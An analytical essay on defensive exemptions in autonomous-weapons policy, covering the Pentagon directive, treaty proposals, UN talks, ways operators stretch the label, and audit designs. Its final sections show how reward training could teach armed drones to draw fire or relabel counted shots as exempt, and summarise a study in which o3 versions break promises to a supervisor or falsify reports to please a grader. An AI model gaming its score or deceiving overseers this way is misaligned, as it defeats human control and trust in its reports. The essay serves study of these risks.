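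Suppose a robotic patrol boat carries a supervised autonomous gun, and a crewed enemy boat five nautical miles away approaches at 10 knots, so it will arrive in half an hour. If the gun were protecting a crewed ship, a weapon intended for such encounters would fall outside the exemption, because an operator has plenty of time to decide. But a gun meant to protect the robotic boat qualifies as long as its use is "for defending" the boat. This is odd, because only the enemy crew's lives are at stake in this encounter.

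Within weeks, Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that the new wording had made it easier to develop a lethal version of Spot, the four-legged robot, as long as its gun protects the robot and aims at equipment.

The arguments for the clause support exempting the defense of drones against sudden attacks, but they don't justify letting a weapon choose its own targets when there is no hurry. Drones are expensive, enemies shoot at them constantly, and a navy would field fewer self-protection systems if it had to convene under secretaries twice for each one. A supervised, drone-mounted gun that fires only at equipment is also very different from a machine that hunts people. The drafters could have limited the exemption to sudden attacks by reusing the words from the local-defense clause.

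The directive includes a flow chart to help officials decide whether a weapon needs review, and the chart states the exemptions even more loosely than the text does. Its question about drones omits "operationally deployed", and its question about crewed platforms omits "local". The full text governs, but a busy program office may well start with the chart.

In the drone clause, "defensive" describes the purpose and little else. The target must be equipment, but the drone can be anywhere the military sends it, including enemy waters.

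### How many weapons have gone through senior review

The Pentagon may not have put any weapon through the directive's Senior Review by 2019. That year a Pentagon spokesperson said that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", according to Human Rights Watch, which examined the 2023 directive with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The Congressional Research Service also knew of no weapon that had gone through it. When activists asked again at a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems.

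This record does not show that the exemptions are too wide. The Congressional Research Service gave a simpler explanation, that the United States was not known to be developing weapons that would need the review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) likewise found no reports that the US military had fielded fully autonomous offensive weapons, though it noted that the Pentagon has never directly denied doing so. Secrecy could also explain the record, at least for the years since 2019.

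The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons may also account for more of the missing reviews than the defensive clauses do. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone made by Anduril that can reportedly find and track targets by itself but leaves the decision to attack to an operator. It also raises the question of how broadly "specific target group" can be read, since a semi-autonomous weapon is allowed to attack a group that an operator has chosen. If a brigade sends a swarm after a tank formation that it spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the swarm may search for them one by one. If it may, a weapon can do much of the searching for targets without the three signatures that a review requires.

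### The criticism and the defense

Human Rights Watch does not object much to the local-defense clause and grants that "such an exception may be legitimate", though it mistakenly describes the weapons in that clause as semi-autonomous. It does not discuss the drone clause, which is more open to criticism. Its main complaint is that the directive prohibits nothing. Weapons that select people as targets need senior review, but the policy allows them if they pass, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in "cases of urgent military need".

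The waiver has become easier to request because, as Scharre notes, any one of three officials can now ask for it, whereas the 2012 text required all three. The new text drops the rule that a waiver could not remove the legal review, although a separate paragraph still requires the services to review the legality of every autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch also criticizes vague terms, above all "appropriate levels of human judgment". It objects to the change from measures that "ensure" a weapon works as expected to measures that "provide sufficient confidence", a phrase Scharre agrees is softer.

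Scharre otherwise sees the 2023 version of the directive mostly as an improvement. Before it, the Pentagon's buying process did not require anyone to ask whether a weapon needed senior review. Now officials must document any finding that a weapon is exempt, ideally once before development and again before fielding. A new working group can advise them, and a reviewed weapon needs a fresh review if its software, mission or targets change substantially. A new rule also requires engagements to stay within an intended area, which Scharre takes to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "that are unbounded in time and geography".

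The duty to document exemptions is an improvement because it creates a record that did not exist before, but it could be stronger. The working group advises on whether a weapon needs review only when the service developing the weapon asks. The directive does not specify who makes the finding that a weapon is exempt, as Human Rights Watch also points out, and nobody outside has to countersign or see that finding. This makes the finding about as reliable as the strike logs in Syria, where the unit that wanted to use force also recorded why it was defensive.

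Human Rights Watch asks for transparency about reviews, and the same argument applies to exemptions. Each year, the Pentagon could publish how many weapons it exempted under each clause without revealing anything about the weapons themselves. If most exemptions relied on the drone clause, Congress would know to scrutinize that clause.

### The 2026 order to revise the directive

In mid-2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive. His *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days to issue an update and called for annual reviews because AI is changing so quickly. The update is supposed to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum does not mention the defensive exemptions. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz note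 that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than external regulators, accountable for AI. The senior review could remain under this arrangement, since the reviewers all work for the Pentagon.

The 90 days had run out by the end of September. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to its policy. Just Security had urged the Pentagon to use the update to clarify its definitions, including "specific target group", and to decide how those definitions apply to AI that plans operations but does not fire weapons. None of its suggestions would change the defensive clauses.

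Hegseth has been trying to speed up defenses against drones, which have been flying over American bases in growing numbers. In a memo dated November 5, he told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force in charge. He wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not hold up the defense against drones, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The corrected copy of the guidance changed how legal reviews reach the Pentagon's top lawyer and deleted a sentence about coordinating a "fielding review" with one of that lawyer's deputies.

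Vincent's account of the memo mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor its exemptions, so the memo probably leaves them unchanged. It could still affect how officials apply them. A supervised autonomous gun that protects a base from attack drones should qualify under the local-defense clause. A gun that shoots down surveillance drones is a harder case, because taking pictures is not an attack, and some of the recent flights have looked like surveillance. An official who sends such a weapon to senior review might now have to report the delay as a risk. Nothing in Vincent's account suggests that an official who wrongly decides no review is necessary would have to make a similar report.

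The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed at the end of September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on December 2 that an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for it. The command would give the Pentagon a stronger advocate for fielding these weapons quickly, and the senior review will matter more if weapons start going through it.

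### An exemption from a ban

In the directive, calling a weapon defensive spares it a review. In a treaty that banned autonomous weapons, it would decide whether the weapon could exist at all. Two physicists, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposed an exemption for such a treaty in a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that campaigns for limits on military robots. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, would require a human decision for every use of force by a robotic weapon. They would allow an exception for "certain strictly defensive systems", such as those that shoot down missiles and artillery shells, under these conditions:

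- human safety is at stake, as when the system protects an inhabited place or vehicle
- people would react too slowly to stop the attack
- an accountable person supervises the system, with as much information and time to intervene as possible
- the system never engages human targets by itself

They also add a rule of necessity that the Pentagon's directive lacks. If a person could still react, the system should hold fire and wait for a human decision until "imperative safety reasons compel an automatic response".

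Under this rule, the time an officer has to decide depends on the size of the attack. In the earlier example, a ship detects missiles 83 seconds before impact. If its defenses need 2.5 seconds for each missile, the system could give an officer about 80 seconds to decide when one missile is coming. If thirty arrive together, the defenses need 75 seconds, so the officer gets about 8. The rule suits a saturation attack better than a fixed engagement cap does, because it leaves people in control only when there is time for it, and nobody has to choose a number of targets in advance.

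Commanders would still dislike a system that waits until the last moment, because it has no second chance if its first shot misses. A cautious navy would want it to fire sooner. Unless the treaty specified how much margin counts as imperative, software engineers would decide that when they set the timer.

Gubrud and Altmann use "defensive" mainly for the weapon itself, but they also define it by target, place and purpose. Their range of targets is narrower than the Pentagon's, because they mean systems that are "purely defensive against incoming projectiles", which leaves out crewed aircraft and patrol boats. Their requirement of an inhabited place or vehicle would also rule out the drone clause entirely. Drones make the wording harder to apply now than in 2013, because a drone that explodes when it hits its target is close enough to a projectile, but one that drops a grenade and flies back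 is not.

They concede that any exemption complicates a treaty, but think a narrow one would not be especially hard to verify, partly because weapons could keep tamper-proof records of their engagements.

### The Red Cross does without the word

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon, those whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people. For the rest it proposes strict limits, set out in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, which it published in October 2025 and reissued that December. States would have to limit:

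- targets, to things that are military by nature, such as missiles and warships (but not, say, a civilian truck that happens to be carrying ammunition)
- how long a weapon operates, and over what area
- the scale of its use, including how many engagements it can undertake
- where it operates, to situations without civilians or civilian objects

A person would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off, as far as feasible. Otherwise the weapon would need a way to destroy or disable itself.

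Defensive weapons are not exempt from any of this. That fits the law of war, which applies the same rules to attackers and defenders. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Having no exemption also means that nobody has to decide whether a given shot was defensive, which depends on motive and is much harder for an officer to check than a target list or a time limit.

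Most existing defensive weapons would meet the proposed limits without an exemption. The ICRC describes the close-in guns that protect ships and the systems that protect vehicles from rockets as examples of restraint in current practice, because they are mostly used against military objects, in places without civilians, and under human supervision. A ship's gun aimed at incoming missiles at sea could meet nearly every proposed limit.

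The ICRC's limit on the number of engagements is harder to apply to defensive weapons, because a ship could run out of permitted shots in a saturation attack. The ICRC does not propose a figure, so a commander might be able to set a high limit for a ship under missile threat and a low one for a weapon searching for radars, but the limit would then depend on the weapon's purpose after all.

A bigger difficulty is that the proposal, read literally, would forbid autonomous systems that intercept rockets over cities, because they operate among civilians by design. Few people would want to ban these systems. The drafters could consider only the airspace where the interception happens when checking for civilians, or exempt systems that shoot only at incoming munitions. Either change would bring back some notion of defense, but would base it on a fact about the target that outsiders could check.

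The ICRC points to older treaties as models, and one of them, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, includes a numerical limit. It does not ban weapons that release fewer than ten explosive submunitions, provided that each submunition is built to detect and engage a single target object and meets some other conditions. That is close to a cap of nine targets per weapon, with no exemption for defense. But the cap applies to each munition, not to the whole attack, so an army could fire a hundred of them in one attack.

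### The UN talks after November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. They decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. ThePrint reported that by March 2026 their expert group was working on a draft that called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over autonomous weapons.

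That phrase does not mention defense, but it could have much the same effect as an exemption. If the right amount of control depends on context, a state can argue that a ship seconds from being hit needs very little. The Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" is similarly flexible, and Just Security notes that the United States told other governments in 2016 that the right level varies with the circumstances. A flexible standard lets each state decide when defense justifies less control, without the conditions that come with an explicit exemption. Germany's leaders claimed roughly the same thing about self-defense itself at Nuremberg, arguing that each state could judge for itself when it was acting in self-defense.

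In August 2026 the ICRC called the expert group's draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The ICRC and the UN Secretary-General jointly renewed their call for binding rules, warning that "the risks have intensified", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The next month the expert group adopted a much weaker report.

The convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended on November 21, was supposed to decide whether to start negotiations. A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates weakened the proposal over the last two days. "Protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still included a commitment to "negotiate, by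 consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone.

The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. In an earlier paper, Russia asked the group to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests. Almost any weapon serves a state's defense interests, so "defense" here covers far more than shooting down a missile. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not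 agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The mandate does not apply the word "defensive" to any weapon, target, place or purpose, and states have not yet agreed on any prohibitions from which defensive weapons could be exempted. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. A treaty written elsewhere would not bind the United States unless it joined, so Directive 3000.09 would still set the definition of defense for American weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite that directive without consulting anyone outside the government.

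## How operators could stretch the exemption in an engagement cap

No state has adopted an engagement cap, so there are no real cases of operators evading one. A hypothetical example can still show how much a cap would depend on the wording of its defensive exemption.

Suppose an army lets its autonomous weapons engage 20 targets an hour and requires an officer's approval for any more. Defensive engagements do not count toward the limit. In one hour of fighting an enemy missile unit, the weapons engage 60 targets: 12 missiles in flight, 8 launchers about to fire, and 40 of the unit's vehicles and depots.

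| What the exemption covers | Exempt | Count toward the cap | Need an officer's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only objects in flight | 12 | 48 | 28 |
| Launchers about to fire as well | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| The whole attacking force | 60 | 0 | 0 |

If the exemption covers the whole attacking force, the cap has almost no effect, because in a war nearly every enemy unit belongs to a force that has attacked. Operators could truthfully say that the depots supply the launchers and that destroying them would make the next attack smaller. The US State Department reasoned similarly in April 2026, when it argued that an existing conflict with Iran removed the need to justify each new attack.

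Exempting only objects in flight hampers defense less than it appears from the table, because the army can still attack targets that count toward the cap. It can use 8 of its 20 engagements on the launchers immediately and have 12 left. The 28 targets that wait for an officer's approval can all be vehicles and depots, and a fuel depot will still be there in ten minutes. The cap would hamper defense if 30 launchers were about to fire, since the last 10 would need approval.

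### How the label widens

Operators could widen the exemption by attacking earlier. A launcher that has raised its missile is about to fire, but an operator might say the same of one that is driving to its firing position or loading at a depot. Israel went much further in 1981 when it bombed the Osirak reactor years before Iraq could have had a nuclear weapon. It would be hard to program a weapon with a limit on how early it may attack. The ICRC points out that classifying an object by its purpose means working out what the enemy intends, and it considers the clues too "nuanced, context-dependent and non-exhaustive" for the general target profiles that autonomous weapons use.

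Operators could also defend a larger area. If an exemption covers threats within 10 kilometers of a base, extending it to 30 kilometers makes the area nine times as large. In September 2002, American aircrews who patrolled southern Iraq bombed a command center at an airfield 240 miles west of Baghdad. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Coalition forces strike Iraqi air defense site* (2002), officials called such strikes "a self-defense measure". A command center can direct fire at distant aircraft, so distance alone does not make the claim false, but the same reasoning would justify bombing every air defense headquarters in the country.

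Operators could also expand the list of things to defend. An exemption written for bases might come to include convoys, drones and allied militias. In 2021, for example, US Africa Command bombed al-Shabab to protect Somali commandos who had no Americans with them. Each addition has its own protected area, which moves with it if it is mobile.

Operators could also accept weaker signs of hostile intent. On the night of April 17, 2002, Major Harry Schmidt, an American F-16 pilot, saw gunfire on the ground near Kandahar, Afghanistan. It came from Canadian soldiers on a training exercise. PBS (2002) reports that an airborne controller told Schmidt to stand by, then asked for more information and told him to hold fire. Schmidt gave the information, declared that he was "rolling in, in self-defense", and dropped a 500-pound bomb that killed four Canadians and seriously injured eight.

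In July 2004, Lieutenant General Bruce Carlson found that Schmidt had used self-defense as a pretext to strike what he had rashly decided was an enemy position, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident*. Carlson reasoned that a pilot who felt threatened should have taken evasive action and waited at a safe distance, but Schmidt flew closer. Schmidt's lawyer replied in The Washington Times (2004) that the Air Force was placating Canada. The lawyer had argued that Schmidt acted in self-defense after seeing gunfire in an area where Taliban and al-Qaeda fighters were known to be.

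Schmidt may have honestly believed that the people below were enemies, and Carlson's finding is consistent with that. Carlson rejected the claim that Schmidt had to bomb them to protect himself. An operator can make an honest mistake about a target and still use self-defense as an excuse to attack it.

### Drawing fire to earn an exemption

A commander can also create the threat by sending drones over enemy territory. Suppose a cap exempts the defense of drones, as the Pentagon's directive exempts it from senior review, and each drone has a protected radius of 5 kilometers. Ten drones could then cover about 785 square kilometers, and anything in that area that threatened one of them would become a defensive target.

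The United States and Britain did something similar with crewed aircraft over Iraq. They had patrolled two no-fly zones since the early 1990s, and Iraqi forces fired at almost every patrol. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The War Before the War* (2004) recounts how Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld explained a change of tactics in September 2002. He said bombing the mobile guns had been "only marginally effective" and not worth the risk to pilots, so the flights had moved to safer areas. Commanders then sent the aircraft back into the most dangerous areas with new orders. If Iraq fired at them, they could strike more valuable targets, such as command centers and communications links, which would justify the risk.

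Between June 2002 and the invasion of March 2003, the coalition dropped 606 bombs on 391 targets. General Michael Moseley, who commanded the air campaign, maintained that all of it was proportionate self-defense. Haag, in *OIF veterans discuss lessons*, reports 651 Iraqi attacks in that period and quotes Moseley as saying that no strikes would have been necessary if Iraq had stopped shooting at or threatening the aircraft. This is a serious argument, since Iraq could have avoided most of the bombing. But Haag also lists a significant strengthening of Iraq's air defenses in the zone as a separate ground for a strike, so holding fire might not always have prevented one.

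The Iraqi attacks were real, so the self-defense claims had a basis. But the Pentagon chose where to fly partly based on what crews could bomb if they were fired on, and those were targets an invading force would want destroyed. John Warden, a retired Air Force planner, said in January 2003 that anything destroyed then "saves some sorties once the war starts".

Commanders had kept the aircraft out of the most dangerous areas because of the risk to pilots, until they and Rumsfeld found a benefit large enough to justify that risk. A commander who sends drones to draw fire risks only equipment, so a much smaller benefit would justify sending them.

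### Mistakes can fill the exemption on their own

Even if every operator is honest, most engagements under a defensive exemption could be mistakes. Suppose a force's sensors follow 1,000 tracks in an hour, including airliners, friendly aircraft, birds and false echoes, and 20 of them are attackers. Its software flags 95 percent of the attackers (19) and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 980 harmless tracks (49). If the weapons fire at everything the software flags, the force will log 68 defensive engagements, of which 49 (72 percent) will be errors, and none of the 68 will count toward a cap of 20 engagements.

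The errors outnumber the attackers because harmless tracks are so much more common. The two numbers would be equal if the software wrongly flagged 1.9 percent of the harmless tracks. For one error per 19 attackers, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless track in a thousand.

The same software does much better in a saturation attack. If 500 of the 1,000 tracks are attackers, it flags 475 of them and 25 harmless ones, so 95 percent of the engagements are correct. An exemption that works well during a large attack can therefore be dangerous on a quiet day. This is a reason to keep it off until an officer declares that an attack has begun. One declaration would cover all targets, but in a surprise attack even that could take seconds the defense doesn't have.

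The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that American Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003 worked largely automatically and that their crews had learned to trust the software. Heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The batteries engaged all nine missiles and almost certainly stopped them all. They also fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three aircrew.

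In that war, Patriot batteries were allowed to engage ballistic missiles and, in self-defense, missiles that home in on radars, but not aircraft. The system had misclassified the two friendly aircraft as those kinds of missile. Friendly aircraft account for two of the eleven engagements the Defense Science Board describes, though two incidents in 41,000 sorties is a very low error rate. The Board also blamed poor communication with other units and the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft, which had performed badly in exercises for years. It recommended giving the operators more control.

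More human control would not eliminate such errors. In 1964, the crews of two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin fired hundreds of shells at boats that were not there. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The ships had been under attack and had shot down two anti-ship missiles and two drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. But the Navy's investigators found the error entirely avoidable and blamed rushed training, failed equipment and habitual miscommunication (Seck, 2025, *Five minutes of chaos*). On December 4, 2026, an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 in the Middle East. The military attributes this to "incorrect targeting" but will not call it friendly fire (Phillips, 2026, *Air Force F-16 downed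 by US aircraft*).

Honest errors also make deliberately false claims of self-defense harder to find. In a log with 49 false alarms, ten such claims look like more false alarms.

### Physical tests instead of stated purpose

The most direct remedy is to define the exemption by what sensors can measure. For example, it might cover only an object that is in flight, approaching a place with people in it, and less than 90 seconds away. An operator's reasons for firing would then be irrelevant. Gubrud and Altmann proposed something similar in 2013, limiting their exemption to incoming projectiles.

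A physical test would block most of the stretching. In the invented example, it exempts only the 12 missiles. A commander could still send drones forward to draw fire, since a missile fired at a drone is incoming and might qualify if the drone were near a base. But the exemption would cover only the shot that stops the missile, not a strike on the launcher or the headquarters behind it. Under that rule, none of the 391 targets the coalition bombed in Iraq would have been exempt.

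Designers could also build the limit into the weapon. An interceptor that cannot hit anything on the ground cannot be used against a depot, however the operator classifies it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses "active shields", weapons with built-in constraints that limit or prevent offensive use, an idea it traces to Eric Drexler. It argues that the constraints do not have to be perfect, because rivals have less to fear from a weapon that would probably succeed in defense and probably fail in a first strike. Locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorization already limit use by technical means. But a state can build other weapons without the constraints, so rivals would also need some assurance that it had not.

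A physical test hampers a real defense mainly because strikes on launchers count against the ordinary allowance. If each of the eight launchers carries four missiles and the army fails to destroy them in time, it will have 32 more missiles to shoot down. It can use its allowance to destroy the launchers, but only if it hasn't already used it on depots, so commanders have a reason to keep some in reserve. Single-purpose interceptors have a different drawback, because a ship has limited space and its captain may want missiles that can do more than one job.

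A physical test also depends on accurate measurement. Patriot's rules allowed it to engage only missiles, but it fired at aircraft because it had misclassified them as missiles.

### A cap on exempt shots

A separate cap on exempt shots would limit the damage from both errors and false labels. Suppose the army in the example allows 30 exempt engagements an hour and counts any more toward the ordinary cap of 20. The 12 shots at missiles fall within the 30. If the operators label all 60 targets defensive, the weapons stop after 50, and an officer has to approve the last 10. In the false-alarm example, the weapons would also stop after 50 of the 68 engagements, but about 36 of those 50 would be mistakes.

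The drawback is that a cap on defensive fire can require human approval in the middle of a saturation attack, which defeats the purpose of the system. The exemption was needed to avoid this problem. An enemy who learns that the cap is 50 can send 60 missiles, and the last 10 will arrive while the weapons are held for approval. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defenses with supervised autonomous modes, for attacks too fast for a person to approve each shot.

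One solution is to cap exempt shots at the number of interceptors the ship or battery carries. The cap could then never stop a real defense, because the interceptors would run out first, but it would still limit other weapons used under a defensive label. Interceptors are also scarce enough to discourage some waste. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) notes that members of Congress have taken an interest in their cost and availability because of the conflicts in Iran and Ukraine. But a cap set this way works poorly for guns and cheap interceptor drones, which a force may have by the thousand.

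The other solution is to use the cap as an alarm. After 30 exempt shots, the system would alert an officer and keep firing unless the officer stopped it. Scharre and Horowitz concede that supervisors of such defenses may be too late to prevent a wrong engagement, but they can stop the ones that would follow. An alarm would barely hinder a real defense, but it wouldn't restrain an officer who wants the shots to continue.

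A high cap on exempt shots works much better when combined with a physical test of what counts as defense. With the cap alone, an operator allowed 200 exempt shots could label 200 attacks on depots as defensive. If only shots at incoming objects qualify, a false label gains the operator little, and the cap can be high enough to defend against a saturation attack.

### Records that nobody can quietly change

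Any check after the fact needs a record that the unit cannot alter. An Air Force lawyer alleged that a unit in Syria falsified its strike log, and without such a record, outsiders still cannot tell whether it did.

Gubrud and Altmann sketched a system that would help. When an operator orders an engagement, the console saves what the operator saw, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. A "glass box", so named because its hardware and software can be inspected, then computes a hash, a short code that would be different if even one bit of the record were changed. The box stores the hash with the time of the order. A similar box on the weapon logs when the weapon fires, so inspectors can confirm that the order came first.

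The state keeps the records, and inspectors from a treaty organization periodically collect their hashes. If the inspectors later suspect a violation, they can ask for the record and compute its hash again. A mismatch shows that someone has altered the record. If the state cannot produce the record, the hash still proves that one existed.

This design was meant to prove that a person had ordered the attack. To test a defensive label, the record would also need the sensor data that the label was based on, such as the target's speed, its heading and what it was approaching. This data should go straight from the sensors to the box, because a hash shows only that nobody changed the record afterward. If an operator types in a false threat, the box will preserve it. The box also can't supply what a camera didn't film.

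Gubrud and Altmann argue that anyone who stole the collected codes would get only "strings of gibberish". The hashes would be meaningless to a thief, but the times stored with them would show how often each weapon had fired. During a war, an enemy could use those times to estimate how many interceptors were left. Collecting the codes weeks later would solve most of this problem.

Recording barely hinders the defense during a saturation attack, because saving a file does not delay a shot. The exception is a weapon that cannot fire unless its recorder works, since a hit on the recorder would disarm the ship. The weapon should keep firing if the recorder fails, but the missing record should trigger an investigation, because otherwise breaking the recorder would be the easiest way to cheat.

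### When an audit deters

Audits discourage false labels only if the expected penalty is greater than the gain. If auditors check a share *a* of exempt engagements and detect a false label with probability *d* when they check it, the penalty *P* and the gain *G* must satisfy

*a* × *d* × *P* > *G*

At an audit rate of 10 percent and a detection rate of 50 percent, a false label has a 5 percent chance of leading to a penalty, so the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain to deter it. If auditors check everything, as Waldman and Paradis propose for strikes that skip normal vetting, the penalty must be more than twice the gain. If they also detect 80 percent of false labels, it must be more than 1.25 times the gain.

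Militaries are unlikely to impose penalties of 20 times the gain. A commander who thinks that destroying 40 vehicles and depots now will save soldiers' lives may consider almost any punishment worth it. Schmidt ignored an instruction to hold fire, and four allied soldiers died. He received a reprimand, lost $5,672 in pay and could no longer fly Air Force aircraft. Even that was unusual, and his lawyer complained that no other pilot in the war on terror had been treated so harshly over friendly-fire deaths. The New York Times obtained the military's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the air war against Islamic State. The newspaper describes several deadly errors, including a strike on a family in a car that the military had wrongly thought was carrying a bomb, and none of them led to a finding of wrongdoing.

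The detection rate is probably well below 50 percent in practice, because an auditor has to distinguish a false label from an honest error, often with little evidence. Waldman and Paradis cite a RAND finding that when American aircraft struck in defense of Iraqi partners, casualty investigators had to rely on unreliable assessments by the Iraqi military.

Auditors could detect false labels more reliably by combining engagements from many hours. In the false-alarm example, the software should produce about 49 false alarms an hour, and by chance alone the number will usually fall between 35 and 63. A unit that adds ten false labels in one hour would report about 59, which is within that range. If it does this for ten hours, it will report about 590 where auditors expect 490, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large. This method works only if the auditors know the software's true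 error rate and the errors are independent of each other. Bad weather or enemy jamming could cause a hundred extra false alarms without anyone cheating.

An audit takes place after the battle, so it does not slow the weapons, but fear of one might slow the people in charge of them. In the earlier example of a ship under attack by 30 missiles, the defenses needed 2.5 seconds for each missile. If an officer hesitates for 10 seconds over whether an auditor will accept the defensive label, the ship loses enough time to stop four missiles. It is therefore better to raise the audit and detection rates than the penalty. Auditors should also judge officers by what their screens showed at the time, which the sealed records would preserve.

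Audits also cannot help if the rules allow the stretching. Moseley said US Central Command's staff had checked every weapon used in the southern no-fly zone for compliance with the rules of engagement. On Rumsfeld's orders, those rules permitted strikes on the more valuable targets, so an independent auditor who applied them would probably have approved nearly every strike.

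## Whether an autonomous system would exploit the exemption itself

Operators apply a defensive exemption too broadly because they want to attack sooner or with less paperwork. An autonomous weapon has no such motive, but it could still misuse the exemption, depending on how its makers built it.

Many existing defenses follow fixed rules. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles close to a warship, fires at objects whose speed and course meet criteria that people have set. It can mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, as Patriot batteries did in 2003. But it does not learn from what it hits, so it will not start treating more things as missiles unless people widen its criteria.

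In reward training, developers let a system try many actions, usually in simulation, score the results, and adjust the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. If the score excludes certain shots, training can teach the system to take more of them, even though nobody intended that. A language model that plans operations can learn to do the same, and it can also write the justification that goes into the log.

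There seems to be no public report of a fielded weapon doing either, so the evidence comes from simple arithmetic and from AI systems used for other tasks.

### How free shots shape training

Suppose developers train a fleet of armed drones under a cap of 20 engagements an hour. Each target destroyed earns one point, each counted engagement above the cap costs two, and each drone lost costs one:

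score = *D* − 2 × max(0, *N* − 20) − *L*

Here *D* is the number of targets destroyed, *N* the number of engagements that count toward the cap, and *L* the number of drones lost. We assume that every shot hits. A 21st counted shot would gain one point and lose two, so the fleet learns to stop at 20. Defensive shots are exempt, so they add to *D* but not to *N*.

The fleet might have a choice of two routes, both with plenty of vehicles and depots to attack. One route also passes enemy launchers, which fire at the drones.

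| | Quiet route | Route past the launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles and depots destroyed (counted) | 20 | 20 |
| Missiles shot down (exempt) | 0 | 15 |
| Drones lost | 0 | 5 |
| Score | 20 | 30 |

Training would favor the route past the launchers unless the penalty for each lost drone exceeded three points. The fleet would learn to draw fire, much as American and British aircraft did over Iraq in 2002, but no commander would have decided on it. Developers might not notice this behavior if the drones flew only a little closer to the enemy than they needed to, though they would probably notice drones flying straight at launchers.

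Relabeling earns an even higher score if training can also change the software that decides which shots are exempt. With 60 vehicles and depots in reach on the quiet route, treating 40 of them as defensive targets would raise the score from 20 to 60. Developers can prevent this with a physical test that training cannot alter. That test would not stop the fleet from provoking missile attacks, however, because those missiles would really be incoming.

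A better score would give no points for exempt shots. The route past the launchers would then earn only 15 points, five fewer than the quiet route. The drones would still learn to shoot down missiles, since any missile that got through could destroy a drone. But they would lose no points for firing at an airliner, so the score would also need a penalty for hitting harmless objects, and the simulation would need enough airliners and friendly aircraft for the penalty to affect what the drones learn.

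### Models that side with their grader

Developers cannot always tell from a system's score what it has learned. In one well-known experiment, a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, investigated a similar problem in language models. They wanted to know whether models do what their developers intend or whatever the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers in training. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

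The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents to change its beliefs about the grader. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found it could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

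This test used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. A second test, in which the model could achieve its goal by falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

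Training a model to cheat also made it follow the grader's supposed preferences more. Reversing the grader's supposed preference on a point of coding style shifted the choices of an ordinary version of the open model gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for a version that had learned to cheat on its tests. The effect was much smaller in another model, Kimi K2.5, where the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

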